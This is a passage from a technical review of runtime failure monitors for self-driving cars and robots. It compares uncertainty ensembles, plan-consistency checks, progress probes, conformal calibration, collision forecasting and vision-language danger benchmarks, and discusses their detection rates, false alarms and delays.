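These rates apply to windows of about three seconds, so a false alarm rate of 4.6% means nearly one a minute, which a passenger would not tolerate for long. The stricter setting would reduce this to two or three an hour, but the monitor would miss almost half of the failures.

SelfOracle is also known for predicting failures up to 6 seconds ahead. Its accuracy held up that far ahead, but Stocco and Calzana warn that the result needs careful interpretation because they built the tracks so that abnormal weather was present and changing almost throughout. An alarm six seconds before a crash in heavy snow may have been a response to snow that had been falling for some time, rather than to the approaching crash.

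### Disagreement among several networks

SelfOracle is now mostly of historical interest. A later approach measures the driving network's uncertainty. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with two such methods in the same simulator.

The better method was a deep ensemble. Developers train the same network several times from different random starting points, then give every copy the same image. Because the copies learned from the same examples, they usually predict similar steering angles on a familiar road, but nothing in training forced them to agree on an unfamiliar one. The variance of their predictions is the uncertainty score, and the threshold comes from a gamma curve fitted to scores from normal driving, as in SelfOracle. The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one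 network repeatedly with randomly chosen parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary.

The test set contained 265 failures. Some happened in extreme or moderate bad weather, and others in sunshine because the researchers had deliberately used faulty driving networks. The failures in sunshine are a particularly good test because the weather and the road were familiar and only the driving was wrong.

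| Method | Failures detected, all conditions | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 samples | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

With the faulty networks, SelfOracle detected 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. It probably detected more at one second because the camera of a car that is already drifting off the road has an unusual view of it. An ensemble of ten networks detected all of these failures one second ahead and 87% three seconds ahead. An ensemble of five was also faster than SelfOracle, needing about 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop processor, compared with 12.8.

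This is a large improvement, but lane-keeping in a simulator at 30 mph is an easy setting. All the copies in an ensemble also learn from the same data, so they can have the same gaps. If none of them had learned that deep water is dangerous, their outputs would agree even as the vehicle drove into a flood.

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more basic objection to the common practice of training a classifier, a network that assigns labels to inputs, and then using its internal state to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some methods check whether an input produces unusual features, the numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a label. Others check whether the network's choice of label is uncertain. Both kinds of check can miss an input that is obviously new.

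In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because its training had not required it to tell the two animals apart. A standard measure of distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

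Confidence had similar problems at a larger scale. The researchers tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set each network's confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. The networks also had low confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs containing several objects, because more than one label was correct.

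Li and colleagues also examined the obvious remedies:

- **Larger networks** helped, but slowly. Even for the largest they tried, trained on data from across the internet, a classifier that had been shown examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features still could not fully separate them.
- **An extra "anything else" category** worked only when the new objects resembled the examples in that category. A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to a porcupine, one of its normal categories.
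- **Training a network to be unsure about a set of outliers** improved detection on most of their tests of new categories, but cost over 10% in accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions.
- **Ensembles** measure uncertainty that comes from having limited data. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, although the world still contains just as many strange things.

Another remedy is to model the normal inputs directly and flag any that are improbable. This sounds like the right question, but it leaves out half of the calculation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar depend on the ratio

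p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar),

and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator.

The paper illustrates the problem with two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Normal inputs are numbers centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones are numbers centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal numbers flags anything far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A crude rule that treats larger numbers as more suspicious does better, at about 0.92, even though it models the normal data poorly. But if the unfamiliar numbers are centred on −2 instead, the crude rule's AUROC falls to about 0.08. The designer cannot tell from the normal data which of these two cases will occur.

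### When unfamiliarity is learnable

The bell curves also help explain why theorists have reached pessimistic conclusions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a condition that must hold for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable, and prove that in some scenarios it is not learnable. They use the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a task is learnable, roughly, if some method, given enough training data, will very probably come close to the best achievable performance in every case the theory allows.

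The main reply is that real monitors may not have to handle scenarios this broad. Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. If the unfamiliar numbers in the example could only be centred on, say, 10, almost any sensible rule would detect them.

Another reply is to ask for a weaker guarantee, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) do in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They replace uniform learnability, which requires a single amount of training data to be enough in every case, with non-uniform learnability, which lets the required amount depend on the case. Several of the negative results then become positive, and the paper gives learning algorithms for the learnable cases. The weaker guarantee is less useful to an engineer, who presumably doesn't know which case applies and so can't tell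 whether the data already collected are enough.

Both papers came out before Li and colleagues raised their objection, and neither refutes it. Ferreira and colleagues' advice to judge monitors by the errors they detect offers a better defence. By that standard, disagreement about the steering angle is relevant evidence even if it is a poor test of whether an input is new. The objection therefore counts most against monitors whose makers claim that they detect unfamiliarity itself. It still matters for the others, because a network that is confidently wrong about something new will often show no internal sign of the error.

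Li and colleagues also advise designers to decide whether to detect a change or cope with it, which seems right. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. Even a worn camera mounting that vibrates can cause it. A car should usually be able to cope with such changes without raising an alarm.

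### Sentinel: do the robot's plans agree?

Robots can succeed even when their inputs are unfamiliar, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs may not indicate failure. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to close a box, then changed the box's size and proportions. The robots still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared camera images with those from earlier successful runs detected every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run. They had detected the change in the box, so their alarms did not distinguish failures from successes.

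The paper's own monitor, Sentinel, checks behaviour instead. It is designed for robots controlled by a generative policy, a network that learns from human demonstrations and produces movements by random sampling. The policy plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again. If it plans 16 steps and carries out 8, for example, the last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one.

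Sentinel checks whether the two plans agree about that period. A robot that is coping may plan to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it shouldn't keep changing its mind. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, since a good policy can sample a left-hand route the first time and a right-hand route the next. Sentinel therefore samples a whole batch of plans at each step and measures the statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one. It adds up these distances as the run continues,

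η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …,

and raises an alarm when η passes a threshold. The running total also catches a robot that is only slightly jittery but stays that way.

This test can't detect a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting an object down in the wrong place, because its plans agree with one another. Sentinel therefore also tests for progress. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text together, receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. The video was essential, because the model declared every run of the box-closing task a failure when given only a single image.

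GPT-4o, one of the two models the researchers used, took 14 seconds on average to answer. They argue that this delay is acceptable because a stalled robot is rarely an emergency and the fast plan test covers erratic movement. This division is sensible, but the slow test would have to catch a robot that smoothly carries a knife towards someone.

The two tests complemented each other. With the altered boxes, the plan test detected 99% of erratic failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. In simulations where robots mostly failed by not making progress, it detected only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair, the combination detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

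### Conformal calibration with 199 successful runs

Sentinel sets the threshold for its plan test using conformal prediction, which uses past scores to limit the error rate. This method doesn't assume the scores follow a particular distribution, so a poor fit in the tail can't make the threshold wrong, as it can with SelfOracle's gamma curve.

Suppose that a robot has completed 199 successful runs, none of which the developers used to train the monitor, and that they will accept false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs. They proceed as follows:

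1. Record the highest score that the monitor gave at any point in each run. For Sentinel's running total, this is the score at the end.
2. Sort the 199 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190.
4. Use the 190th smallest score as the threshold.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only reduce this chance. In general, with n runs and a limit of δ, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the lowest score.

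The limit applies to whole runs, so a robot that completes 200 successful runs a day can still average up to ten false alarms a day. It is also an average over the possible sets of calibration runs. For any one set of 199, the true false-alarm rate will typically be between 2% and 8%.

The number of calibration runs determines how low the limit can be. With 19 runs, a 5% limit requires setting the threshold at the largest score. With ten runs, it would require the eleventh smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the lowest possible limit is 1/11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chair-pushing robot on ten runs, so this standard argument cannot guarantee a 5% limit there.

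A much more serious restriction is that the method **limits false alarms but does not limit missed failures**. Suppose a monitor ignores the robot and gives each run a random score. Calibrated on 199 runs, it would still meet the 5% limit on false alarms, but it would detect only about 5% of failures. The calibration uses no failed runs, so it can't show how failed runs score. Agia and colleagues state that their approach has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that providing one would require unsuccessful runs as well. Even that guarantee would cover only failures like the ones collected.

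The bound on false alarms can also fail in an unprecedented situation, because it depends on the new run resembling the earlier ones. In the box experiment, for example, the image-comparison monitors had thresholds at the 95th percentile of successful runs. They raised false alarms in roughly 5% of runs with the usual boxes, but the rate was 100% with the altered boxes.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, recommends separating formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical results, and describes interventions triggered by uncertainty as immature. A conformal threshold provides statistical evidence about false alarms, but developers have only empirical results on how well it detects failures.

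### FAIL-Detect, RoboMonitor and Progress Probes

FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues presented in 2025, also learns only from successful runs. It gives a high score to observations or internal states that would be unusual in such runs. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested it on a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A version that used the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.904 across six simulated tasks. When the researchers trained it on three of the tasks and tested it on the other three, its AUROC fell to 0.634. The AUROC of a version that used camera images fell from 0.881 to 0.667.

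A new task produces new images and activations whether or not the robot succeeds. Much of what FAIL-Detect measured was probably this novelty, which would explain the fall.

Progress Probes, the monitor that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose, uses the same activations differently. For each moment t of a successful run of length T, the researchers calculate the fraction of the run that remains, 1 − t/T. They then fit a linear probe, which is simply a weighted sum of the activations, to estimate this fraction. During a new run, the monitor compares the estimate with what the clock would suggest:

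score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/average length of a successful run).

Suppose successful runs last 40 seconds on average. After 20 seconds, half of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which means the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor does not penalise a robot for being ahead of schedule.

The probe worked about as well on new tasks as on old ones. In simulation, the AUROC for whole runs was 0.909 on all six tasks and 0.900 on unseen ones. On a real robot arm, where the researchers scored individual moments, the corresponding figures were 0.78 and 0.81. The probe adds almost no computing time, because the robot's network has already calculated the activations.

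For pouring coffee beans with the real arm, the monitor's AUROC was 0.26, worse than guessing, when the training data included that task, and 0.84 when it didn't. Each real task had only 20 test runs, so the difference is more likely due to the small sample than to the monitor. The researchers suggest that spilling a few beans changes the image too little to affect the activations much. If so, the monitor shares a weakness with the network it reads, because it can't detect a problem that the network's activations don't reflect.

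In the same comparison, Sentinel's plan test scored 0.477 in simulation, about the same as guessing. The researchers left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so they did not test Sentinel as a whole. The plan test may have scored poorly because this robot's plans mostly stayed consistent when it failed, and the test cannot detect such failures. Whatever the reason, a monitor that works on one kind of robot policy may not work on another.

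*RoboMonitor* takes the more conventional approach of learning from failures. Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) first trained it on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, partly by having it predict what the cameras would show after a given action. They then trained it on a smaller set of runs in which people had marked each phase of the task, any failure, and the moment of completion. In use, it needs only the instruction and the camera images, so it can monitor a robot without access to the robot's own software.

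The researchers ran 40 trials with a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a tote. The robot failed 18 times. RoboMonitor detected 15 of these failures, and the robot then recovered by itself from 13 of them. No false alarm triggered a recovery. Each judgement took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 14 seconds for Sentinel's vision-language model. These are good results for a working system, but with only 18 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

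The monitor's dependence on labelled examples was clearer in a harder offline test. The researchers measured average precision, which reaches 100% when the monitor ranks every failure above every normal moment. For failures, it rose from 46% after training on 52 labelled runs to 72% after training on 100. Recognition of the task's phase hardly improved, from 93.1% to 93.6%. Failures are rare and varied, so a monitor presumably needs many more examples to learn them than to learn the normal course of a task.

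### Evidence on new kinds of failure

In an unprecedented situation, the most important property of a monitor is whether it can detect a kind of failure its makers never saw. The published tests only come close to measuring this.

| Monitor | What it watches | Trained on failures? | What tests show about transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | Camera images | No | Detected many failures in new weather, with more false alarms; weak on faulty driving in sunshine |
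| Deep ensemble | Disagreement about steering | No | Detected most failures in new weather and with faulty networks |
| Sentinel | Agreement of plans; video of progress | No | Worked with altered objects; the plan test alone was near chance on another robot policy |
| FAIL-Detect | Images or activations | No | Fell sharply on new tasks in simulation |
| RoboMonitor | Video and the instruction | Yes | No reported test on withheld kinds of failure |
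| Progress Probes | Activations | No | Held up on new tasks; no separate test on withheld kinds of failure |

A robot can fail at a new task in a familiar way. If a monitor detects a missed grip on a block and later on a spoon, this shows only that it can recognise the same kind of failure in a new setting, not that it can detect a new kind.

An advantage of training a monitor only on successes is that every failure is new to it, so each one it detects is some evidence that it can detect unexpected failures. A failure that RoboMonitor detects, however, may closely resemble one of its labelled examples. RoboMonitor may still do well on new kinds of failure, because it may have learned something general about what a task going wrong looks like, but the 15 detected failures don't show whether it would.

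The simpler version of SAFE, another monitor in the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, learned from 300 failed runs as well as 300 successful ones. In simulation, its AUROC was 0.930 on all tasks and 0.896 on unseen ones, so it remained about level with Progress Probes. On the real arm, its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.60. Training on failures seems to have helped transfer most where the failures were similar and plentiful.

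Even the success-only monitors have faced a fairly narrow range of failures, mostly from bad weather, altered or moved objects, and robots that were not very good at their tasks. Their makers could also choose designs with those failures in mind. Sentinel's two tests divide failures into erratic movement and lack of progress, and Agia and colleagues acknowledge that these categories may not cover every failure. For example, a robot could wipe a table smoothly and on schedule with a cloth soaked in the wrong chemical.

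Monitors can also detect failures too late. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the Progress Probes monitor had detected 19% of failed runs by the halfway point, 54% by three-quarters and 64% by the end. Detection this late is often good enough for packing reels, because a robot can pick up a dropped reel and try again. It is too late to prevent a collision or an acid spill, so in those cases the monitor has to forecast what the robot's next actions will cause.

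## Predicting whether the next actions will cause harm

Lin and colleagues argue that a monitor should predict violations of the safety rule itself rather than look for unfamiliar inputs. In their cart-pole experiment, the network often handled unfamiliar inputs well, and they add that a system can stay safe even when its network makes a mistake. Familiar inputs can also be dangerous. In their simulations, cars came too close to walls and other vehicles even under the conditions used in training, where an unfamiliarity score would presumably have been low.

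### Forecasting the robustness score

Lin and colleagues' monitor forecasts the robustness score, which is the smallest margin by which a system keeps a rule. In their experiments, the rule is to stay at least a distance c from every obstacle. At each time step, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the vehicle's position, speed and heading over the last five steps.
2. A neural network uses these to forecast the next five steps.
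3. The monitor finds the smallest forecast distance to any obstacle and subtracts c. The result is the predicted score, ρ̂.
4. It compares ρ̂ with an allowance C for forecasting error, and raises an alarm if ρ̂ is smaller than C.

Suppose a small car has to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls, and the network forecasts a closest approach of 0.55 m. The predicted score is the difference, 0.25 m. If the allowance is 0.15 m, no alarm is triggered, because the car should keep the rule even if the forecast distance is somewhat too high. The same forecast triggers an alarm if the allowance is 0.30 m, which is more than the score.

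The allowance C is based on the monitor's past errors. Five steps after each forecast, the monitor can calculate the actual score ρ. The difference ρ̂ − ρ measures how over-optimistic the forecast was. If the designers will accept forecasts that are too optimistic by more than C 10% of the time, they can set C at the 90th percentile of past differences.

This is ordinary conformal prediction, which becomes unreliable when new cases stop resembling the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. It keeps adjusting the error level δₜ that the monitor uses to choose C:

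δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target error rate, γ controls the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest forecast whose outcome is known was too optimistic by more than the allowance, and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and γ to 0.005, so each error lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. After ten errors in a row, δₜ falls from 0.1 to 0.055, and the monitor sets C at the 94.5th percentile of past differences instead of the 90th. The allowance grows and alarms become more frequent.

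Nine successes cancel one error, so the error rate settles near one in ten. Because this requires no assumption about where the data come from, it still holds when the vehicle enters conditions nobody foresaw.

### Why the long-run average does not cover the next moment

The price of dropping that assumption is a weaker guarantee. Ordinary conformal prediction limits the chance of an error in the next case, but adaptive conformal prediction limits only the average over many steps. With Lin and colleagues' settings, their bound on the average error rate over T steps works out at

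0.1 + 21/T.

The bound on the error rate is very close to 10% over 10,000 steps. Over 200 steps, the longest run in one of the experiments, it is 20.5%, which allows 41 errors. Over 20 steps it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound also does not restrict when the errors happen. The forecasts could be right for 160 steps and wrong for the next 40, just as the car enters a flood, and the average would still be within the limit. The monitor widens its allowance during a run of errors, but only a little at a time. It also detects a wrong forecast only five steps later, when the car may already have crashed.

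Even a useless monitor could meet the target. If it raised an alarm at nine steps out of every ten, whatever the car was doing, and declared the car perfectly safe at the tenth, its long-run error rate would be exactly 10%. The guarantee is therefore a reasonable check on a monitor's calibration over months of operation, but only tests can provide evidence that it will catch a particular danger.

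### Collision forecasts for two simulated cars

Lin and colleagues tested their monitor on two simulated vehicles. One was a small car that used 21 laser distance readings to steer around a square of corridors 1.5 m wide. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers removed some of the readings or added noise. The other was a race car on a two-lane track. It had trained with one other vehicle on the track, and the researchers added up to four more.

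The table gives results for the most severe version of each change. A warning can come at most five steps ahead.

| Condition | Method | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser readings missing | Forecast alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
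| Noisy laser readings | Forecast alone | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Up to five other vehicles | Forecast alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The adaptive allowance made the monitor more cautious, so it caught more violations but also raised more false alarms. Retraining reduced the false alarms in two of the three conditions. To retrain, the researchers saved the stretches in which the forecast had been badly wrong, grouped similar ones together and trained a new forecasting network for each group. They kept the old network because a retrained network became more accurate on the difficult parts of the course but less accurate on the rest. During a run, the monitor uses whichever network best matches the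 current movements.

The retrained monitor has the best results in the table, but it was retrained on data collected under the new condition. A vehicle that encounters a condition for the first time has only the original network and the adaptive allowance. With five laser readings missing, that combination predicted 56% of violations, hardly more than the forecast alone. It did much better with noise and extra traffic, so performance in a new situation probably depends a good deal on the kind of change.

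Lin and colleagues also tested robust conformal prediction, which gives a stronger guarantee if conditions change by no more than a set amount. In all their experiments, conditions changed by more than that amount. Designers who can't say in advance what will go wrong usually can't say how large the change will be either.

### ReAP: scoring an action before the robot carries it out

Lin and colleagues' monitor forecasts movement from past movement, so if the controller has just selected a swerve, the forecast can't reflect it until the swerve begins. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's proposed action as well as past movement.

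The researchers built ReAP in two stages, starting with a detector that gives a risk score from 0 to 1 based on the current camera images. They trained it on successful and failed runs, without labels for when each failure began. The target score stayed at 0 throughout each successful run and rose steadily from 0 to 1 over each failed run, since the early part of a failed run often looks normal.

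The detector compresses the images into a short list of numbers. In the second stage, the researchers trained a predictor to calculate how those numbers would change if the robot carried out its proposed action. Predicting these numbers is much faster than generating an image of the future. The detector scores the predicted numbers as if they came from a real image. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current score or the predicted one crosses its threshold.

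Liu and colleagues tested ReAP in four simulated settings, each pairing a robot policy with a set of tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. ReAP averaged 0.80. In three of the four settings, at least one other monitor was more accurate, but ReAP offered a better combination of accuracy and early warning. With the policy OpenVLA, for example, the monitor FIPER scored 0.81 and ReAP 0.77, but FIPER's alarms typically came long after the failure had begun.

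On average, ReAP's alarms came before the failure began. With OpenVLA, it detected about 61 of 75 failures, with an average lead of 8% of the run, or roughly 43 control steps. With another policy, π₀, it detected about 47 of 60, with an average lead of roughly 24 steps. These averages exclude the failures that ReAP missed, and they are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began.

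This lead is longer than the forecast, which covered ten steps for π₀ and only one for OpenVLA. Most of the lead must therefore have come from signs of trouble that the networks had learned to detect early. Extending the forecast to 20 or 30 steps gave slightly worse results than ten.

The proposed action still seems to matter. When the researchers replaced it with an action from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. At one threshold setting, the predictor caught 17 of the 75 OpenVLA failures that the detector missed, and the detector caught four that the predictor missed. Using both together also raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs, which would be far too many for most uses. With π₀, it raised false alarms in only three of 90.

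On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. The researchers recorded the alarms but did not use them to stop the robot, so the trials don't show how many failures stopping it would have prevented.

ReAP has two further limits in unprecedented situations. First, it learned from failures, and on three tasks it had not trained on, its balanced accuracy was only 0.68, even after the researchers had set its thresholds using successful runs of those tasks. The other monitors in that comparison did no better. Second, it predicts whether the task will fail rather than whether the robot will cause harm. A robot that stacks the plates correctly but knocks over a child on the way would count as a success in ReAP's training data. Developers could label runs as harmful instead, but there should be few harmful runs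 to learn from.

### Using general knowledge to foresee danger

A monitor that learns only from a robot's own runs has little basis for predicting a kind of accident that never happened during those runs. Vision-language models are trained on large amounts of text and images, which include descriptions of many kinds of accidents. Such a model can recognise the danger of a metal spoon in a microwave oven, or a hot drink near a small child, even if no developer has written a rule about either.

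*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of this knowledge leading models have. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, draws on reports from US hospital emergency departments. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, judge its severity, and say how a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk.

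In September 2025, the three best models chose the right injury in 92% of the written scenarios on average. Scores were lower for judging actions, reaching at most 74% for an action's effect on the risk and 66% for the severity of the injury that might follow. This gap matters because a monitor has to judge actions. Performance also fell when the models watched videos instead of reading descriptions, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

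### A robot that brakes before a ceiling fixture falls

A robot that recognises a danger still has to work out when to brake. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) connect a vision-language model to the controls of a simulated four-legged robot. In one scenario, the robot walks towards a ceiling fixture that has partly come loose. The floor underneath is clear, so a monitor that checks only for obstacles in the robot's path detects no problem.

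The method combines the model's general knowledge with ordinary physics:

1. The vision-language model receives a short video and measurements of how the fixture has moved. It identifies the fixture as loose, predicts that it will fall, and gives an interval during which it may come down.
2. The software generates up to 17 possible falls, with release times spread evenly over the interval, and calculates where the fixture would be at each moment.
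3. It adds the size of the fixture and a margin for error, which comes from conformal prediction with 1,000 earlier trajectories.
4. Fifty times a second, it checks whether the robot could still brake without entering the space that the fixture might occupy. If the robot's next movement would remove that option, the software alters the movement as little as necessary.

In the trial the paper describes in detail, the robot began to brake at 2.88 seconds, nearly three seconds before the fixture fell at 5.80 seconds. After the fall, it walked around the debris. Without the prediction, the robot walked under the fixture and collided with it. The researchers chose this trial as an illustration, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

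Their benchmark covers falling fixtures, stacks of blocks hit by a ball, and toppling dominoes, with 150 runs for each method. The robot avoided every collision in 99.3% of runs when it predicted how objects would move, and in 43.3% when it used the same braking manoeuvre but considered only objects' current positions.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The version without prediction ignored an object until its lowest point came within 0.55 m of the floor. An object falling from 2.5 m covers that last 0.55 m in less than a tenth of a second, so that robot had almost no chance of avoiding it. Stopping also counted as a safe result whether or not the robot reached its goal, so the score doesn't measure how often the robot stopped unnecessarily. The margin for error made little difference, since the robot was safe in 148 of 150 runs without it and 149 with it.

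In one output printed in the paper, the model gave the release interval as 0 to 8 seconds, the whole period of the forecast, so it predicted that the fixture could fall but not when. That was enough, because the software could keep the robot out of the space underneath for the whole period. This works when the robot can take another route or wait, but a car that assumed any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment would hardly move in a city.

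The developers had also partly prepared the robot for this danger. They wrote no rule about loose fixtures, but they put the fixture on a list of objects to track, with its size and a model of how it would fall. Kim and colleagues state that hazards from objects not on the list are outside the method's scope. The method also assumes that the robot does not affect how the objects move, so it does not cover cases where the robot itself knocks over the stack. The method still shortens the catalogue considerably, because developers have to list objects instead of everything that might happen to them.

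### How well models judge timing

Some dangers require a precise judgement of time. ASIMOV-2.0 includes 287 generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds, in which a scene may turn from safe to dangerous. Among other tasks, models must identify the last moment when an intervention could have prevented the injury, and their answers are compared with those of human raters.

In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the human answer by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second of it in 56% of the videos. An answer 0.75 seconds too late would use up most of the one second that the car in the braking example had at 13.4 m/s.

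Even these scores probably overstate how well the model would do as a live monitor. The question is about an injury that an intervention "could have prevented", so the model appears to answer in hindsight, after seeing the whole clip, whereas a live monitor has to decide before the accident. Jindal and colleagues also discarded videos when human raters disagreed substantially about the timing, which removes many of the harder cases. The average error counts early and late answers equally, although an alarm half a second early is usually harmless and one half a second late may be useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer earlier than GPT-5.

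*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, is closer to live monitoring. It contains 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous in a home. Models received each video in two-second pieces and had to identify when the danger began. For every video, people had marked the moment when the robot's dangerous course became visible and the point of no return. An alarm was on time if it came between the first moment and 0.2 seconds before the second.

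| Model | Too early | On time | After the deadline | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 28% | 32% |

HD-Guard is the researchers' own monitor. InternVL3.5-8B, a fairly small open model, was on time most often, but in only 22% of the videos. It raised the alarm too early more than twice as often as on time. An alarm raised before any visible sign of danger is a false alarm that happens to precede an accident. Every video shows a dangerous situation, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms in ordinary housework, where a robot would presumably spend nearly all its time.

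Developers have replaced many of these models with newer ones, which may well do better, but the more recent evidence bears on timing only indirectly. Vector Institute's *When AI watches and listens* reports that pinpointing when an event happens was the hardest of three tasks in a general video benchmark. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 25.4% on that task, and the best open model scored 2.8%. The robotics model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* is substantially better than its predecessors at respecting physical safety limits, but judging when to intervene is a different skill. The ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in Google DeepMind's *Evals* is more relevant because it tests whether an AI agent triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close.

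In its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transportation.

### Better reasoning takes longer

Models usually judge danger better when they are larger or reason for longer, but both take time. Jindal and colleagues gave models a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest load it could lift, and asked them to point to objects that the robot could safely handle. The best of the leading models broke the limits in 38.6% of cases. More reasoning generally reduced errors, particularly for small models, although GPT models did not improve consistently between medium and high reasoning effort.

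The delay matters more for some machines than for others. The table shows how far a household robot moving at 0.5 m/s and a car moving at 13.4 m/s would travel before each monitor produced a result. The monitors ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| Monitor | Time to answer | Robot travels | Car travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP's detector | 0.01 s | 0.5 cm | 13 cm |
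| RoboMonitor | 0.2 s | 10 cm | 2.7 m |
| HD-Guard | 3.1 s | 1.6 m | 42 m |
| Qwen3-Omni, a larger reasoning model | 6.25 s | 3.1 m | 84 m |
| Sentinel's vision-language model | 14 s | 7 m | 188 m |

HD-Guard combines two models and is meant to provide both speed and good reasoning. The smaller model checks the video continuously and labels each frame green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot immediately. A yellow label triggers the larger model to analyse the scene, while the smaller one keeps checking the video and can still stop the robot. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards timely alarms, HD-Guard scored 24.9, compared with 18.0 for the smaller model alone and 19.4 for Qwen3-Omni. HD-Guard took almost the same time as the smaller model alone.

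This design is sensible, but a three-second delay is still long. Pu and colleagues suggest that HD-Guard's tendency to react early, by 2.4 seconds on average, compensates for the delay. That would cover only about three-quarters of it, and reacting early also causes premature alarms. To save time, the larger model receives only the last two frames. In one case it missed a hazard because the crucial evidence was in earlier frames, which is a little like Uber's software discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions.

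Another solution is to train a small model to reason more efficiently. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 additional examples of respecting physical limits. It then broke the limits less often than any other model they tested, and its reasoning became about half as long. The training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of problems.

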